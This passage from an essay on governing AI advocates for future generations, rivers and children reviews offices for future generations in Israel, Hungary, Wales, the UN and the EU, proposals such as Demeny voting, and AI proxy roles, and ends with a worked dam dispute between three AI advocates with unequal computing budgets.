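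| Campaign groups | They act when nobody else will | Donors may prefer dramatic causes | Their boards or members |
| Randomly chosen citizens | They have no donors or voters to please | They bear today's costs and depend on the organisers for information | The organisers, though a panel soon disbands anyway |
| AI developers | They understand the system and can repair it | They may sell to companies that the advocate should oppose | Their owners, while customers can only leave |

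In several rows, the people who hold the power of removal share the conflict of interest. Living voters can dismiss a government that neglects future generations, but they also benefit when it spends future generations' money on the living. A campaign group's members may like exaggeration that a regulator would punish. A good arrangement would give the power of removal to someone whose interests differ from the appointer's, much as the Whanganui's two guardians need the approval of both the iwi and a minister.

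Who should appoint the advocate also depends on the beneficiary. Parents are the natural choice for a small child, with a court able to remove the advocate if the parents misuse it. For a river, a people who have fished it for centuries have a better claim than a national charity, and they will suffer if the advocate does its job badly. For people in 2100, an independent commissioner could choose the advocate, and randomly chosen citizens could review its instructions every few years.

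AI developers should not appoint advocates. They already shape every advocate's default behavior by training the model, whoever writes its instructions. Letting them also choose the advocate would remove one of the few checks on those defaults.

### Offices for future generations

Several countries have already appointed people to speak for future generations. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commission in 2001 and chose a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. Shoham could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills that might affect future generations. He was entitled to enough time to prepare his opinion, so in practice he could delay a bill. Some Knesset members resented the interference and the cost. The Knesset appointed nobody to replace him when his term ended in 2006, and abolished the post in 2010.

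Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. Fülöp could investigate complaints from the public, obtain documents and call on polluters to stop. A new constitution took effect in 2012 and merged the separate ombudsmen into one office, where the advocate for future generations became a deputy with a smaller staff and less power to act alone.

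The Welsh commissioner has weaker powers and has lasted longer. Under a 2015 law, Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the future and can make recommendations to them. The bodies must publish a response but can reject the advice if they give a good reason. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing the cost and the environmental damage. Howe's opposition probably helped, although the government was short of money and might have cancelled the road anyway. The same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the 2015 law to challenge a school closure.

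The Israeli and Hungarian offices could obstruct powerful people, and they lost their powers within a decade. Three cases are too few to prove that strong offices always fail, and Hungary was reorganising all its ombudsmen at the time. But an AI advocate able to delay legislation would make the same enemies, who could weaken it more quietly. Abolishing Shoham's post took a public vote, whereas an official could soften an AI's instructions or cut its computing budget in an afternoon, so changes to either should require a published decision.

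The United Nations has struggled even to fill such a post. *Coming soon*, a blog post from the United Nations University (UNU), traces the idea to a 1987 report. In 2021 the secretary-general announced an envoy for future generations, but in the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations governments agreed only to "take note" of the proposal. UNU reports that two weeks after the summit that adopted the declaration, the secretary-general confirmed plans to appoint someone "in the coming weeks". Officials have since prepared the job's terms and budget, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*. But the UN still had no envoy in August 2026, when *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reviewed progress. It has instead planned a network of staff across its agencies to encourage long-term thinking.

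The European Union has a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. The president of the European Commission can make him resign, and the European Parliament can force out the whole Commission. *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (European Commission, 2026) describes his main product so far, a strategy that includes a "youth check" on new policies and an index of fairness between generations. A panel of 150 randomly selected citizens contributed 24 recommendations to the strategy, and the Commission has promised a progress report in early 2028.

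The European Commission's strategy on intergenerational fairness is not binding (Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy*, 2026). Commissioner Glenn Micallef said that agreeing on what intergenerational fairness means was the hardest part of drafting it (EPC's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*). JESC, a Jesuit group that had campaigned for a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, complains that the final text contains no definition (*Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*). An AI instructed to promote "intergenerational fairness" would have to supply its own definition.

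### Reserved seats and votes for children

Others would put representatives of the future inside parliament. Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that environmental organisations should choose some members to act as proxies for future people and other species. Members of those organisations would then have a second vote, and other citizens might ask why trade union members should not have one too. Kristian Skagen Ekeli suggested in 2009 that if a bill threatened future people, one third of a parliament could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum. This needs no special seats, but a minority could use it to delay bills it disliked for other reasons.

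Some theorists would reserve seats for young people, who will live longer with the results. Campos doubts that youth is a good substitute for foresight, and cites research in which young adults took more risks and thought more in terms of urgency than older ones.

Under another proposal, parents would cast an extra vote for each child. It is often called Demeny voting, after Paul Demeny, a demographer who suggested it in 1986. Politicians in Germany and Hungary have discussed versions of it, but neither country has adopted one.

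In an unpublished draft, *A Case for Thinking of the Children*, Barta (2024) uses a story about an island to defend letting parents vote on behalf of their children. Adam, Eve, their young son Seth and a selfish stranger called Narcissus have to make decisions together. If only adults vote, Eve can support Seth's interests only by giving up some of her own influence, while Narcissus gives up nothing. If Eve also casts a vote for Seth, she can support both his interests and her own. Barta accepts that some parents would misuse the vote, but argues that parents only have to serve children better than the average voter does.

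Campos raises four objections. Power would pass to middle-aged adults. Large families would gain more power than small ones. Parents would have a duty to vote in their children's interest, which would add a second layer of representation between the child and the politician. And parents would probably use the extra ballots to repeat their own votes. Barta's comparison with the average voter is a fair answer to the worry about bad parents, but it doesn't answer the last objection, because copying Eve's vote gives Eve more power whether or not it helps Seth.

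An AI could cast the child's vote separately from the parents' votes. But Barta estimates that children have at least a quarter of all human interests, on the assumption that people are evenly spread across ages up to 72:

$$\frac{18}{72} = 25\%$$

If one company's model cast a quarter of the votes in a national election, a small bias in its defaults could choose the government.

### A voice without a vote

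The right to speak and the right to decide can be separated. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, call these voice rights and decision rights, and use them to distinguish four roles for an AI:

| Role | Voice? | Decision? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Sets aside time on the agenda for future people's concerns |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Reports how a growing city would affect nearby wildlife |
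| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides a conservation budget using fixed measures |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues and votes as a member of a wildlife board |

Scheuermann and Aristidou warn that decision rights raise hard questions about moral and legal responsibility. Roles without decision rights can also carry real power. A facilitator that puts the future last on the agenda, when people are ready to leave, affects the outcome even if it never comments on the issue. An optimizer's seemingly neutral results depend on whether someone chose to count rare species or hectares of forest.

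For most beings that cannot instruct an AI, the consultant is the best of the four. It can raise points that nobody else has a reason to raise, and people who can be questioned and dismissed still make the decision. But those people can ignore its advice. The Welsh rule would help, since it makes public bodies publish their reasons for rejecting advice.

Scheuermann and Aristidou want stakeholders and experts to decide which rights an AI gets. Unborn stakeholders cannot take part, so the decision would fall to the experts and whoever appoints them.

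In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine an AI that learns a citizen's political views and speaks for that citizen in a legislature of millions of proxies. They add that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations. These proxies might not have votes, but they could help draft policy and argue, for example, for preserving forests. Schneier and Sanders note that the law already gives children representatives in court and recognises rights of nature in hundreds of places.

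They warn that an ordinary voter's proxy might misread its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked. People who leave politics to their proxies might also forget how to argue and compromise, or come to believe the AI's version of their opinions. Their main remedy for misreading is for the proxy to check its guesses with its owner, who can correct them.

An AI proxy for animals or future people cannot check its decisions with those it represents. Schneier and Sanders write that "we" could instruct such proxies to represent these groups appropriately, but loggers and conservationists would write very different instructions for a forest's proxy. Some other risks, such as undetected hacking, are also greater. A voter may notice if her hacked proxy starts supporting a party she hates, but a hacked proxy for people in 2100 could recommend almost anything and still sound plausible.

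### Three advocates for one river

Suppose a power company wants to dam a river, and three bodies each appoint an AI advocate for the people who will use the river in 2100. The regional government's advocate recommends a small dam after 2050 if droughts get worse. The advocate for a foundation that the power company funds recommends a large dam now, because later generations will want cheap, clean electricity. The advocate for the council of an Indigenous people on the lower river opposes any dam, because it would end the salmon run. The government spends $500,000 on computing for the case, the foundation $5 million and the Indigenous council $20,000.

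The foundation's money matters even if all three use the same model, because more computing lets an advocate try out more arguments. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of containing an argument that would change the decision. If the council can afford four drafts, the foundation can afford 1,000:

$$1 - 0.99^{4} \approx 4\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

If each draft had a 50% chance instead, the council's four drafts would be enough 94% of the time. The gap in budgets therefore does the most harm when good arguments are hard to find. Kulveit raised the same worry about corporations with stronger AIs.

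The government could recognise **one official advocate** for future users and refuse to hear the others. This would stop the parties competing on computing power at the hearing, but the foundation could spend its $5 million on influencing who is appointed and what instructions they receive. The hearing would include the Indigenous council's case only if the official advocate chose to present it. A later government could also abolish the advocate, as Israel did with its commission, or cut its powers, as Hungary did with its ombudsman.

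**Open competition.** Saward's argument for many competing portraits supports letting all three speak. The council's advocate might show that the foundation's forecast of electricity prices leaves out cheaper solar panels, a mistake that might go unchallenged if the foundation had the only advocate. But open competition does not correct unequal budgets. A page limit would only partly offset them, because the foundation could still pick its best ten pages from 1,000 drafts.

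**A court** could appoint an independent hydrologist, reject repetitive filings and make each side disclose its instructions, data and funding. In some legal systems, it could also order the company to pay part of the council's costs. That would narrow the gap in computing, though the richer side could better afford an appeal. Courts are good at deciding whether a permit followed the law, but the law will rarely settle whether people in 2100 should have salmon or cheaper power.

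The region could set up a citizens' panel by choosing 50 residents at random, paying them for several weekends and letting them question all three advocates. The organisers could run the advocates on the same model with the same computing allowance, and charge the company that wants the dam a fee to cover it. This option does the most to offset unequal budgets, but the foundation could still prepare its arguments beforehand on its own machines. The better remedy is to give the council enough public money to prepare too. The panel would also have biases, since its members all pay today's electricity bills and the organisers choose who briefs them.

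The panel seems the best place to hear the dispute, as long as all three advocates may speak and a court can enforce the rules on disclosure and funding. The elected government should still make the decision, because voters can remove it, and it should publish its response to the panel's recommendation.

Before the hearing, the panel should ask each body which of its arguments it would make in its own name. The company can say that it wants to sell electricity. The Indigenous council can say that its people belong to the river and want their grandchildren to fish there, which is a stronger argument than a guess about strangers in 2100. The advocates would then have less to disagree about, but they would still need to estimate how dry the region will become, what power will cost and whether the salmon could return if someone later removed the dam. If the salmon could not return, the panel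 would have a good reason to recommend waiting, since a later generation could still build the dam. The panel should also ask what the region would burn for electricity in the meantime.
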